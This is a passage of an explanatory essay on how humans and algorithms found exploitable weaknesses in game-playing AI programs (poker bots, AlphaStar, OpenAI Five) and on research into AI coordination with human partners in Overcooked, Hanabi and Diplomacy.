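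Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, calls this a relatively decisive win for the humans, statistically significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. Spice and Watts called it a statistical tie in the official announcement, which was generous to Claudico. Missing the 95% threshold doesn't make the two sides equal, and the best estimate was still a margin that professionals would consider very large.

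Claudico resembled Libratus without most of the later improvements. It played from a strategy for a simplified game, which had taken several months to compute on 961 processor cores. On the last betting round it computed a new strategy during play, using what *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes as an unsafe method. On the three earlier rounds it rounded unfamiliar bets. If a bet was x times the pot, and the nearest sizes in the simplified game were A and B, Claudico treated the bet as A with probability

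(B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))

and as B otherwise. Suppose the opponent bet 100 into a pot of 500, and the nearest sizes were 0 (a check) and a quarter of the pot. Then x is 0.2, and Claudico treated the bet as a check one time in six. The formula gives exactly 1/2 at the size that Libratus later added between two neighbouring sizes overnight, so Libratus was filling each gap at the point where this kind of rounding is most uncertain.

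Rounding a bet also left Claudico with the wrong pot size for the rest of the hand. In one hand, it held an ace and a four of the same suit and had put almost 10,000 of its 20,000 chips into the pot before the flop, but its simplified version of the hand recorded about 7,000. It folded, although it needed a 25% chance of winning for a call to be profitable and had about 33% against the opponent's pair of nines.

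In another hand, a professional raised by slightly less than the smallest raise Claudico had prepared for. The rounding rule had about a 3% chance of treating that raise as a call, and this time it did. Claudico later folded a strong hand after committing three quarters of its chips. Ganzfried and Polk reviewed the logs together and agreed that both folds would have been reasonable if the pot had been the size Claudico had recorded.

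Players couldn't trigger these blunders at will, because they depended on a random draw, but a player who knew about the rounding could keep betting amounts that fell into the gaps and wait for one to happen. Polk considered this Claudico's biggest weakness, and Ganzfried agreed that such mistakes add up against opponents trying to cause them. According to the *Los Angeles Times* article *Artificial intelligence bot vs. the poker pros* (2015), the professionals were taking notes on Claudico's habits, while the program kept no record of theirs.

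Claudico's other weakness was in how it chose hands for very large bluffs. Suppose the shared cards include three spades, and Claudico has a worthless three and two. An opponent with two spades has a flush and will probably call. If neither of Claudico's cards is a spade, the opponent could hold any of 45 pairs of spades. If the three is a spade, only 36 pairs remain, so the hand is better for bluffing. Claudico treated the two hands alike because it grouped hands on the last round by their chance of winning, which is close to zero for both.

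Claudico's designers noticed this during the match and removed the largest bets from its options on the last round. Kim later told Ganzfried that, by the professionals' own analysis, Claudico had been making money with those bets. The designers may have fixed a real flaw but made the program's results worse. Sandholm and Brown later fixed most of the rounding problem in Libratus, which computed replies to the actual bets on the later rounds.

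### Attempts against Libratus and Pluribus

Kim and Les returned in January 2017 with two other specialists to play Libratus. They again looked for bet sizes the program handled badly, but overnight it repaired some of the gaps that rounding bet sizes still left in the first betting round.

Brown and Sandholm write that Libratus used its professional opponents' ability to find potential weaknesses to narrow the gaps in its strategy. The professionals may have found some profitable bets, but they still lost.

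Pluribus had no overnight repairs, so any weakness would have remained open for all 12 days of its main match. Brown and Sandholm took its fairly steady results as a sign that the professionals had not found one, but the results were too noisy to be strong evidence of this. The standard error was 25 mbb/game over 10,000 hands, which implies about 35 for each half of the match and 50 for the difference between the halves. Pluribus's win rate would have had to fall by about 100 mbb/game from the first half to the second to be clearly distinguishable from luck. An exploit worth 50 mbb/game would have been valuable to any professional and could easily have gone unnoticed in the results.

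### Local best response

People can reveal only the weaknesses they find. Computing the best possible opponent for a program would give an exact answer, but this is infeasible in no-limit hold'em. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced an approximation called local best response that takes little computation. It requires the program's strategy, meaning the probability of each action with every hand the program could hold.

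At the start of a hand, local best response gives equal probability to every pair of cards the program might have. After each of the program's actions, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. The probabilities are exact because it uses the program's real strategy. Pluribus updates probabilities for its opponents' cards in the same way, but it has to assume a strategy for those opponents.

When it has to act, the algorithm considers a fixed list of bets and estimates what each would earn if nobody bet again afterwards. Take a pot of P with no bet to call. Let f be the probability that the program folds to a bet of a, and w the algorithm's chance of winning against the hands that don't fold. The bet is worth

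f · P + (1 − f) · [w · (P + a) − (1 − w) · a].

Suppose the pot is 100, and the program would fold 60% of its hands to a bet of 100. The algorithm's hand beats half of the hands that would fold but only 20% of those that would call. If it checks, it wins the pot 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20% = 38% of the time, so it earns 38 on average. If it bets, it earns 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (0.2 × 200 − 0.8 × 100) = 44 on average. The algorithm therefore bluffs, purely because the program folds too much in this position.

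Local best response plays by the rules of poker, so its average winnings can't exceed those of the best possible opponent. They are therefore a lower limit on exploitability, which may be much higher. Lisý and Bowling checked this on a player who always calls. The ideal reply is to wait for the last card and then bet everything with any hand that is more likely than not to win. This happens in half of all hands, and the bet wins three times out of four. With 200 big blinds each, the average gain is ½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won only 34 when it could bet from the start, because it bet everything as soon as it was slightly ahead. When it could bet only in the last two rounds, it won 49.

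Lisý and Bowling then tested two programs from the University of Alberta, both called Hyperborean, as well as Slumbot and Act1, which placed second and third in the 2016 computer poker competition. The winner, Baby Tartanian8, was not available in time. They also tested an experimental strategy that treated every hand separately but included very few bet sizes. In *DeepStack*, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) ran the same tests on their own program. The table gives the algorithm's winnings in mbb/game under three sets of options, with losses shown as negative numbers.

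| Strategy tested | Folding and calling only | Pot-sized and all-in bets too, on the last two rounds | 56 bet sizes, on the last two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (2013) | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean (2014) | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot (2016) | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 (2016) | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Every hand separate, few bet sizes | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |
| DeepStack | −428 | −383 | −775 |
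| Always folding | 250 | 750 | 750 |

Each of the four competition programs could lose more than four times as much as a player who folds every hand. Yet the matches among the top three programs in the 2016 competition were all decided by less than 24 mbb/game. The programs looked almost equally strong because none of them searched for weaknesses in the others.

The programs had nearly always prepared for the pot-sized and all-in bets in the middle column, so they did little or no rounding there. Most of that loss must have come from putting different hands into the same bucket. A program that uses one strategy for a whole bucket will sometimes call when it should fold, or fold when it should call.

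Treating every hand separately removed that weakness, but memory limits restricted the experimental strategy to two bet sizes, and it still took up almost two terabytes. Local best response used other bet sizes to beat it by 2,403 mbb/game. Randomly choosing which known size to round each bet to, as Claudico did, reduced the loss only to about 1,981 mbb/game. Lisý and Bowling concluded that programs would need a substantially different approach to come close to an equilibrium in the full game.

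### DeepStack and the limits of beating professionals

DeepStack, published a few months later, took such an approach. Each time it has to act, it solves a small game starting from the current position, then discards the solution, so it stores no strategy for the whole game. On the first two rounds it looks ahead only to the end of the round, where a neural network estimates what each hand would be worth. Moravčík and colleagues trained the main networks on 11 million randomly generated poker situations, which they had solved with versions of counterfactual regret minimization.

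Between actions, DeepStack keeps a list of the probability of each hand it could hold and a list of limits on what the opponent should be able to earn with each of hers. Neither list changes when the opponent bets. DeepStack puts the real bet into the next small game, so it never has to round the bet. The limits serve the same purpose as the fixed payments in Libratus's safe method, and they let DeepStack play soundly without inferring the opponent's cards from her bets. It does estimate her range at the start of each betting round, but mainly to save time.

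Moravčík and colleagues proved that this method keeps exploitability below

k₁ε + k₂/√T,

where ε is the largest error in the network's estimates, T is the number of iterations in each calculation, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. The proof requires DeepStack to consider every legal bet. To play at human speed, it considered only two or three sizes for its own next bet, and the guarantee no longer applied.

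In late 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against DeepStack over the Internet. DeepStack won by 486 ± 40 mbb/game after adjustment for luck. Eleven players completed the requested 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. Brown and Sandholm object that these professionals did not specialize in two-player poker, so its overall margin can't be compared with the 147 mbb/game by which Libratus beat specialists.

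Neither margin measures exploitability. Moravčík and colleagues give the example of Rock-Paper-Scissors, where someone who almost always plays rock is easy to exploit but still draws on average against an equilibrium player. Poker professionals also have difficulty finding a program's worst case, because they see its cards only at a showdown and a few thousand hands cover a tiny part of the game. The local best response algorithm has access to how the program would act with each possible hand. A program can therefore beat every professional it plays and still lose several big blinds per hand to such an algorithm.

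Local best response lost to DeepStack under every set of options. This is better evidence of sound play than the wins over people, but it isn't proof, because local best response can lose heavily to a strategy that does have a weakness. When Lisý and Bowling restricted both sides to the bet sizes used by the experimental strategy in the table, a perfect opponent would have beaten that strategy by 90 mbb/game, but local best response lost to it by 536 mbb/game. Moravčík and colleagues accept this limitation and conclude only that finding DeepStack's flaws would take a more sophisticated search.

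### MaNa and the army that kept turning back

No comparable algorithm exists for StarCraft, and most of the evidence comes from human players. After losing five games to AlphaStar, MaNa played one more live on January 24, 2019, against a new version that had to move the game camera.

MaNa loaded a few strong ground units, called Immortals, into a flying transport and dropped them at the edge of AlphaStar's base. AlphaStar turned its whole army back to defend. MaNa picked up his units and left, then returned when the army set out again. A human professional would probably have left a few units at home after the second drop. AlphaStar kept bringing back its entire army, which gave MaNa time to build a force that could beat it.

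*AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report on the fan site TL.net, credits MaNa's win to careful scouting and a strong army of Immortals, which defeated AlphaStar's mass of Stalker units. Korzekwa puts more weight on MaNa's harassment with drops and describes AlphaStar's blatant failure to manage its units sensibly. The two accounts are compatible, since the drops gave MaNa time and he learned from scouting what to build.

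The drops worked several times within one game, but MaNa had no second game to repeat them in. Korzekwa considers three explanations for the program's defeat. Controlling the camera may have been too difficult for the new version, which seemed less able to deal with events on opposite sides of the map. It may also have lost because it had trained for less time than the agents that beat MaNa in December. Agents with a similar amount of training had lost 94% of their games against the December agents. Finally, all the versions may have had the same flaw, which MaNa needed six games to find.

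Korzekwa favoured the first two explanations but could not rule out the third. The third deserves to be taken seriously because the agent's estimated rating, according to the TL.net report, was above 7,000, higher than any that AlphaStar later achieved on the public server. If the estimate was roughly right, an agent could be very strong against most opponents and still be unable to counter a simple trick.

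### The 2019 ladder games

During AlphaStar's anonymous games on Blizzard's public server, players who suspected they had faced it began to post recordings. One was Lowko, a Dutch player and commentator, who won his game. His opponent lifted its buildings off the ground when the game was already lost and dropped workers into his base to attack his army.

These suspicions can be checked against the recordings, which store every command. Human players assign groups of units to keys to select them quickly. Lowko's opponent never did, and Korzekwa knew of nobody who plays at a high level without these groups. Other suspected AlphaStar accounts didn't use them either. DeepMind reported that one set of accounts had lost its anonymity, which suggests that players had identified at least some of them correctly. But it did not confirm that each recording showed AlphaStar, so any single example could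 be a mistake.

Korzekwa reports that the suspected agents in the recordings repeatedly crowded their armies into dangerous bottlenecks to reach a single well-placed enemy unit, kept to plans that were clearly failing, and trapped themselves inside their bases with their own buildings. Players often build across the entrance to a base to keep attackers out, but they need to leave a gap for their own army. The poor scouting that Huang and colleagues noticed would also make it harder to react to attacks, since a player who doesn't see an attack being prepared has little time to adapt.

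People could beat even the final version of AlphaStar, which lost 29 of its 90 ladder games. DeepMind's results don't show how many of those losses involved such faults, or whether anyone could have repeated a trick against the same agent. Korzekwa thought the agents suspected of being AlphaStar did not seem to learn defences against the kind of harassment MaNa had used, but based this on scattered games.

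The best-known later games add little evidence about how people can beat AlphaStar. Joona Sotala, a leading professional known as Serral, played it informally at the BlizzCon convention in November 2019 and lost most of the games. He was using the convention's equipment instead of his own, and he played only a handful of games, so he had no time to study the program.

### Creeps, wands and long games in Dota 2

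OpenAI's first Dota program played a one-on-one version of the game. In August 2017, a professional called Pajkatt beat it with an unusual early purchase, an item called a magic wand, that the program had not met in training. OpenAI added the wand to the training games. The program then beat leading professionals, but when the public could play it at The International, the game's annual championship, people found other weaknesses. OpenAI described three:

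- A player could draw the program's creeps away as soon as they appeared and lead dozens of them around the map until they died.
- Two cheap items made a player's hero fast enough to catch and kill the program's hero early on.
- A very skilled player could kill it at the start by landing several spells in quick succession.

The first two needed knowledge more than skill, and other players could copy them. OpenAI wrote that it could fix these faults the way it had fixed the problem with the wand, but argued that the five-player game would need a program that could handle strange situations it had never encountered.

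OpenAI Five lost both of its games at The International in August 2018, one to the Brazilian team paiN Gaming and one to a team of well-known Chinese players. OpenAI said the program had kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game. This pattern fits a weakness that Berner and colleagues describe from earlier in training, when the program looked for large battles instead of gathering resources for later. It often won quickly if the battles went well, but if it fell behind, it could not recover and lost in games of more than 45 minutes.

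Further training seems to have fixed much of this. The later program concentrated resources on its strongest heroes and avoided battles when it was behind. Nobody programmed the change. Self-play removed a weakness that people had also been able to exploit.

After the program beat the world champions in April 2019, OpenAI opened it to the public for four days. Berner and colleagues explain that one victory over a top team did not show whether creative opponents could exploit it consistently. The public test drew 3,193 teams, and 29 of them beat the program, winning 42 of the 7,257 games. The program's wins include 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, some before play had properly begun. Without those, it won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%.

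The average team played only about two games, which left little time to learn, so a win rate that high doesn't prove that there was nothing to exploit. One team won ten games in a row. An evenly matched team would do that only about once in a thousand attempts, so this team had almost certainly found something repeatable. If it won no other games, the other 28 teams that won at least once had 32 wins between them.

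Its method was split-pushing, in which heroes attack towers in different parts of the map at the same time and avoid a battle between the full teams. Berner and colleagues say that even the final program relied heavily on large group battles, so the tactic may have kept the program out of the fights it handled best. OpenAI ended the training run on April 22, the day after the public games closed, which left almost no time to fix the weakness.

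### Why the weaknesses were there

People learned to beat the StarCraft and Dota programs as they gained experience. Brown and Sandholm suggest in a note to their Pluribus paper that this may be because the training methods did not guarantee reaching a Nash equilibrium. If AlphaStar had played an equilibrium strategy, MaNa's transport could not have given him a lasting advantage.

An exploitable strategy in a two-player zero-sum game is by definition not an equilibrium strategy, but a training method that is guaranteed to converge to equilibrium can still produce an exploitable program. Slumbot, Act1 and Hyperborean were trained by counterfactual regret minimization, which has this guarantee, and Lisý and Bowling note that recent competition programs come close to equilibrium within their simplified games. Local best response still won thousands of mbb/game from them, because the guarantee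 covered only the simplified game and they had weaknesses in what the simplification left out. Pluribus had no such guarantee with six players, yet its opponents found no obvious way to beat it in the time they had.

Gaps in what the programs had practised explain more of the cases. Claudico had not prepared for bets between its chosen sizes, and the one-on-one Dota program had never encountered an early magic wand. Korzekwa similarly argues that agents learn to defend only against tactics that other agents use, and that it is unclear whether any agent had tried MaNa's drops in training. Counterfactual regret minimization is less likely to overlook a whole line of play because it tries the alternatives systematically within its simplified game, whereas AlphaStar and OpenAI Five learned from whatever games their training opponents happened to produce.

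Researchers later trained programs that reliably beat superhuman Go programs by steering them into unusual positions. Both players in Go can see the whole board, so hidden information is probably not the main reason the poker, StarCraft and Dota 2 programs can be beaten.

Scripted parts may have contributed to OpenAI Five's losses in Dota 2. The program bought items by hand-written rules, so it could not learn to buy something to stop an opponent's plan. Berner and colleagues believed that it could eventually have played better without the scripts, but nobody tested whether it would also have been harder to exploit. Scripts can't explain AlphaStar's losses in StarCraft, because AlphaStar itself chose what to build.

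The programs stayed the same while people learned, so a trick could work ten times in a row, but this does not explain why it worked the first time. A fixed strategy with a weakness gets worse results as more people hear about the weakness. Human professionals have weaknesses too, but they usually notice when they have lost to the same attack twice.

### Stronger exploiters for StarCraft

If gaps in training are the main problem, better training opponents should help. Huang and colleagues doubted that AlphaStar's exploiters had found all the weaknesses in its league, so in their own program, ROA-Star, they gave exploiters particular strategies to pursue instead of leaving them to discover an attack by chance. They report that these exploiters were much better at finding weaknesses, and that the resulting league produced a stronger agent than AlphaStar's method did, with far less computing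 power.

This is good evidence that AlphaStar's exploiters missed some weaknesses, and that an agent can become harder to exploit without a new learning algorithm. It doesn't establish how exploitable ROA-Star still is because, as with local best response, one kind of attacker's failure doesn't limit how much another could win. A stricter test would give professionals the same fixed agent for several weeks, with recordings of every game and a reward for any trick that worked repeatedly.

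## Where a model of the other players does help

The poker programs beat excellent opponents in a game where players gain only by winning chips from each other. A model of the other players helps more when those players are weak, because there is more to win from them. It also helps more when they are partners, because a misunderstanding then hurts both sides.

### Winning more from weak opponents

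In the betting game, equilibrium play earns 0.75 on average, while a bettor who knows that the caller always folds can earn 1.0. But he may be wrong about her, or she may be folding on purpose to tempt him into bluffing every time. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) shows that a player can pursue the extra winnings and still be sure of averaging at least the value of the game only if he risks no more than the opponent's mistakes have already given away.

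Some mistakes lose nothing against an equilibrium strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock breaks even on average against an opponent who chooses among the three moves at random with equal probability. If that opponent switches to paper to exploit the mistake, she risks points she hasn't won. Ganzfried and Sandholm call a mistake a gift if it loses against an equilibrium strategy. They proved that, apart from trivial cases, a player can safely leave equilibrium only in games where the opponent can make gifts.

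Their method keeps a budget k, which starts at zero. In each round, the player considers every strategy that would fall at most k short of the game's value v against the worst possible opponent. She picks the one that earns the most against her model of the actual opponent, then updates the budget:

next k = k + u(σ, a) − v,

where u(σ, a) is the average payoff of her strategy σ against the action a that the opponent took. Take Rock-Paper-Scissors with a fourth gesture that loses 0.3 points to each of the others, and suppose she believes that her opponent favours rock. The value of this game is zero.

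| Round | Budget | Her rock, paper, scissors | Opponent plays | Her average result | New budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | Fourth gesture | +0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 33%, 63%, 3% | Rock | +0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 5%, 95%, 0% | Scissors | −0.9 | 0 |

After round 3 she has to return to the even mixture. The opponent's switch to scissors erased her gains, including the 0.3 that equilibrium play would have kept, but it could not push her average below zero. The budget counts average results because a lucky win isn't a gift, and a player who risked her actual winnings would lose the guarantee.

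Learning an opponent's habits is slow even in a simple game. Suppose the bettor bluffs with 60% of his worthless hands instead of 50%. He then bets 80% of the time instead of 75%, and the caller needs about 300 hands before that difference reaches two standard errors. Always calling against him would earn her an extra 0.05 per hand. In full poker, any particular river situation is rare, folded hands stay hidden, and the opponent may change his habits in the meantime. Overbluffing also costs the bettor nothing against an equilibrium caller, so a caller who insists on safety has to wait for a mistake that does cost him before she can act on what she has learned.

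Jeary and Turrini (2023), in a later paper also called *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, point out that such methods have worked in small games, where the equilibrium is usually known in advance. No-limit hold'em programs have only an approximation, so they can't guarantee the value of the game. Jeary and Turrini therefore measure safety against the worst result the program could get with its approximate strategy. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) proposes a similar standard, under which a program must not become more exploitable by adapting to an opponent. This standard is easier to meet, but it protects a program only as well as its original strategy did.

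### Why a partner's mistake is different

A program playing a two-player zero-sum game can plan for the best possible opponent, and a real opponent's mistakes can only help it. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small examples to show how this changes when both players receive the same reward. In the competitive example, the program picks a branch worth 3 points against the best opponent and gets 7 when the human errs. When the players cooperate, the program picks a branch worth 8 points under the best joint play, but the human's error leaves it with 1, the worst result available.

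Partners can also fail to coordinate without either making a mistake. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A program trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and earns 1 point with its own copy, but a separately trained program has probably settled on another. Two strangers who choose at random among the nine earn 0.11 points on average. They would do much better by choosing the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can both single out.

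It is an equilibrium for both players to choose the same 1-point lever, but if they follow different equilibria, their levers won't match. The same problem arises with the lemonade stands in the discussion of six-player poker.

### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen that both can see in full. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Both receive 20 points per soup, so unlike opponents in poker, StarCraft and Dota 2, they don't have opposed interests.

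The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They trained one network to imitate the play in half of this data, then trained an agent by reinforcement learning with that imitator as its partner. The other agents learned by self-play or in a population of agents that trained together. Sixty people recruited online each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent.

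The agent trained with the imitator scored higher than the other two agents in three kitchens and about as high as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulations with an artificial human partner. Carroll and colleagues suggest that real people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits. In one ring-shaped kitchen, those agents acted as if everyone would walk in the same direction, and kept bumping into the human until the human gave way.

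The imitator modeled people in general and learned nothing about the particular person in the kitchen. It also predicted people poorly in some layouts. Carroll and colleagues suggested that a self-play agent trained in many kitchens might learn more general ways of cooperating and need less human data.

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, using a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens. They trained an agent purely by self-play, then had 80 people play with it and several other agents in two of the original kitchens, which it had never seen. It scored significantly higher than an agent that had trained in those kitchens with a varied population. It scored lower than E3T, the leading method for single kitchens, but participants rated it the better partner and found it more adaptable. It also bumped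 into them less often.

This weakens the case that cooperation requires human data, but not the case for modelling a partner. E3T also learns without human data, and it has a network that predicts its partner's actions. Because E3T had practised in the test kitchens, its higher score doesn't show how much the predictions helped.

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained several self-play agents across generated kitchens and kept early, middle and late versions of each. A new agent then practised with this group, and had to predict the next state of the kitchen as well as choose actions. Since the next state depends partly on what the partner does, the prediction task rewards learning about the partner.

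With 73 human participants, the new agent scored significantly higher than the five other methods tested, which included the one by Jha and colleagues but not E3T. Removing the prediction task lowered scores with unfamiliar AI partners. A linear decoder could also read from the agent's memory whether its partner was an early, middle or late version, and became more accurate during a game. The agent seemed to use this information. In one situation, it usually put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled and could be expected to add another. With a weak partner, it tended to use the onion to complete a soup in a different pot.

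In games with people, the same decoder's estimates loosely matched how much experience those people said they had. Zhang and colleagues caution that the memory holds a broad estimate of skill but little about what a particular partner intends. Still, like the soup-making agents of Mon-Williams and colleagues, their agent learned something about the individual it was playing with, and it did so without any human examples.

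### OpenAI Five with human teammates

Dota 2 counts as a two-player zero-sum game only if each team acts as one player. When people replace some of OpenAI Five's agents, the two teams' interests are still opposed, but the members of the mixed team no longer share one policy and may have different ideas of what to do next.

At the event where OpenAI Five beat OG in April 2019, OpenAI also showed a cooperative mode, in which people played alongside copies of the program on the same team. OpenAI had not trained the program with human partners. According to *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, the agents could communicate parts of their plans to their human teammates, which made some collaboration possible. The paper gives no scores for these games.

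Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that mixed teams did well in Dota, but argue that the program's individual skill may explain this. A hero that fights extremely well helps its team even if it ignores its teammates. A test of cooperation would have to compare teams with equally skilled members, some used to playing together and some not. The demonstration did not do this.

### Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, two to five players see each other's cards but not their own. They work together to build five stacks, one for each colour, from 1 to 5. On each turn a player can play a card, discard one, or spend one of a limited supply of tokens to point out all the cards of one colour or number in a teammate's hand. A perfect score is 25, and three wrong plays end the game. Hanabi has hidden cards, as poker does, but its players share a goal and want their actions to reveal information.

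Hanabi players don't have enough hint tokens to describe every card, so they infer the intentions behind hints. If a teammate points out a single red card when the red stack is empty, it is probably a red 1, since there would be little reason to mention it otherwise. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), Bard, Foerster and colleagues note that even beginners do this in their first game, and propose Hanabi as a test of theory of mind. Ten agents trained separately by the same method each averaged at least 20 points in two-player games with their own copies. When the researchers paired different agents, scores fell sharply, in some cases almost to zero.

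Hu and colleagues traced part of the problem to arbitrary choices of colour. Swapping red and blue throughout a game changes nothing important, so one agent can use a red hint to mean "play your newest card" while another uses blue. Their method, other-play, relabels the colours at random for each player during training. Conventions that rely on a particular colour then fail, so the agents have to find ones that don't. Without other-play, a leading self-play method scored 23.97 with a copy of itself and 2.52 with separately trained agents. Other-play barely changed the first score but raised the second to 15.32, or to 22.07 if the agents also learned to predict which of their cards were playable.

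Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 people from a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. Participants averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second, counting points scored before a third mistake. They made three mistakes in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% of games with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with other versions of itself that differed only in their random starting points, so compatibility with similar programs predicted compatibility with people poorly.

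Newer methods outperform other-play. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues trained artificial partners on more than 100,000 two-player games between people, then refined their play while keeping it close to the human examples. The table shows the average score of several methods over 1,000 games with these partners. Three mistakes in a game reduced its score to zero.

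| How the agent learned | Average score |
|---|---|
| Self-play | 10.16 |
| Other-play | 13.91 |
| Practice with an imitator of people, trained on 1,858 games | 19.41 |
| Off-belief learning, without human data | 21.04 |
| Practice with an imitator trained on the full collection | 22.59 |
| The artificial partners themselves | 22.76 |

The agent that practised with the better imitator did almost as well with the artificial partners as they did with each other. The test favoured this agent, because the imitator and the partners learned from the same games. Off-belief learning came close to the same result without human data, by building a form of reasoning about other players into training. At the first level, an agent interprets earlier actions as if a random player had chosen them, so it learns little from a hint beyond the literal content. At each later level, it interprets them as if an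 agent from the level below had chosen them. The agent in the table came from level 4.

These scores come from artificial partners that imitate members of an online community with its own published conventions. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) studied how much people rely on meaning beyond the literal content of hints. They calculated the chance that each played card would fail, given only the visible cards and the literal content of the hints, then subtracted the actual failure rate. The difference was 26.2 percentage points for pairs of people, but −0.6 for pairs of rule-based programs.

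Fukushima and colleagues also analysed 2,040 earlier games between people and three hand-written programs. Two programs chose hints by reasoning about how the human would interpret them, and the third, called Outer, did not. Judged by the literal hints alone, the cards people played were about equally risky with each program, with a predicted failure rate of 38% to 41%. People failed on 34.4% of their plays with Outer, but on 14.4% with the better of the other two. Two participants supplied more than half of the plays, but the difference from Outer also appeared when the researchers compared games that the same person played with different programs. The comparison is unusually direct evidence that reasoning about a partner's interpretation helps.

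### Diplomacy without conversation

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players command armies and fleets in Europe before the First World War. Everyone sees the whole board, writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. A unit usually can't dislodge another without support, which may come from a different player's unit. Players therefore need allies, but only one can win outright, and no agreement is binding. The players' interests are opposed overall, but the game, like six-player poker, lacks the two-player property. Unlike poker, it allows alliances.

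Researchers often study a version of Diplomacy without conversation. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) presents DORA, a program that learned by self-play with no human data and reached superhuman level in a two-player version of the game. With seven players, a single agent trained on human games lost by a wide margin to six copies of DORA. But a single DORA, which had learned to play only among its own copies, did no better than average among six agents trained on human games. The experiment didn't test DORA against people.

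Its successor, Diplodocus, kept self-play but started from a network that imitated people. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes how training penalised strategies for moving away from that network. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games. AlphaStar used a similar penalty, mainly to find good strategies in a huge space of actions. In Diplomacy, staying close to human play also made the program's expectations of the other players more accurate.

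### How Cicero used conversation

Cicero, which Meta's researchers presented in 2022, played the full game of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in private messages between turns. It learned to predict moves and write messages by training on online games between people, more than 40,000 of which included conversations. On each turn it worked roughly as follows.

1. **Predict from people's habits.** A network read the board and Cicero's conversations, and estimated the probability of each player's possible orders. If France had promised to support an attack, support became more likely.
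2. **Allow for self-interest.** Cicero adjusted these probabilities towards orders that would benefit the player giving them. Because the value of one player's orders depends on everyone else's, it repeated the calculation for all seven players until it had a consistent set of predictions.
3. **Choose its own orders.** It looked for orders that did well on average against those predictions, with a smaller preference for orders that a person might give.
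4. **Write messages to fit the plan.** A language model received the orders Cicero intended for itself and those it had in mind for the recipient, and wrote a message consistent with both. Other networks filtered out messages that made no sense or would have harmed its position.
5. **Start again when replies arrived.** A refusal or a new offer could change the predictions, and with them the plan.

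The adjustment in step 2 gives an order a the probability

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ),

where τ(a) is the prediction from human habits, Q(a) is the order's expected value to the player giving it, and λ sets how strongly the program trusts those habits. Suppose France has promised support, and the network gives an 80% chance that it will keep its word and 20% that it will attack instead. If attacking is worth 0.1 more to France, a λ of 0.1 lowers the chance of support to about 60%, and a λ of 0.03 lowers it to about 12%.

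Calculating what each order was worth made Cicero harder to trick with false messages. In human games, a message such as "I'm glad you agreed to leave Paris" usually follows a real agreement, so a program that only imitated people might leave Paris after receiving that message, even if it had never agreed to.

Cicero played 40 games anonymously in an online league, against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. No version of Cicero without predictions of other players was tested in the league, so we can't tell from the result how much those predictions contributed.

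Cicero's predictions went further than a poker range because they depended on what a particular person had said, as well as on moves that anyone might have made. Cicero still represented a player's intentions as the orders that player was likely to give, and it took everyone's goal, a high score, from the rules. It also kept no record of individuals between games, so a player's betrayal in one game did not affect how Cicero treated them in the next.

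## Why hidden information and real-time play did not require general cognition

Winning at poker or StarCraft depends only on the moves a player makes, so a program can win without choosing them the way a person does. Someone facing a well-timed bluff can't tell whether it came from a judgement about his nerves or from a table of regret values. It was still natural to expect a program to need general abilities, because strong human players read opponents, remember what they have seen, plan and improvise, and they use the same abilities outside the game.

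### What met each demand

| The game demands | A person might | The programs used |
|---|---|---|
| Acting without seeing the opponent's cards | Study the opponent's habits | Ranges worked out from an assumed strategy, and play close to an equilibrium |
| Bluffing | Sense when the opponent is afraid | Mixed strategies, with bluffing rates that follow from the size of the bet |
| Keeping track of hidden units | Remember what a scout saw and guess the rest | A recurrent memory shaped by training |
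| Planning over thousands of moves | Set goals and subgoals | Reinforcement learning on a very large scale |
| Facing an unfamiliar opponent | Adjust during the match | Practice against copies, past versions or a league |
| Acting several times a second | Rely on drilled reflexes and quick judgement | A trained policy that goes from observation to action with no deliberation |

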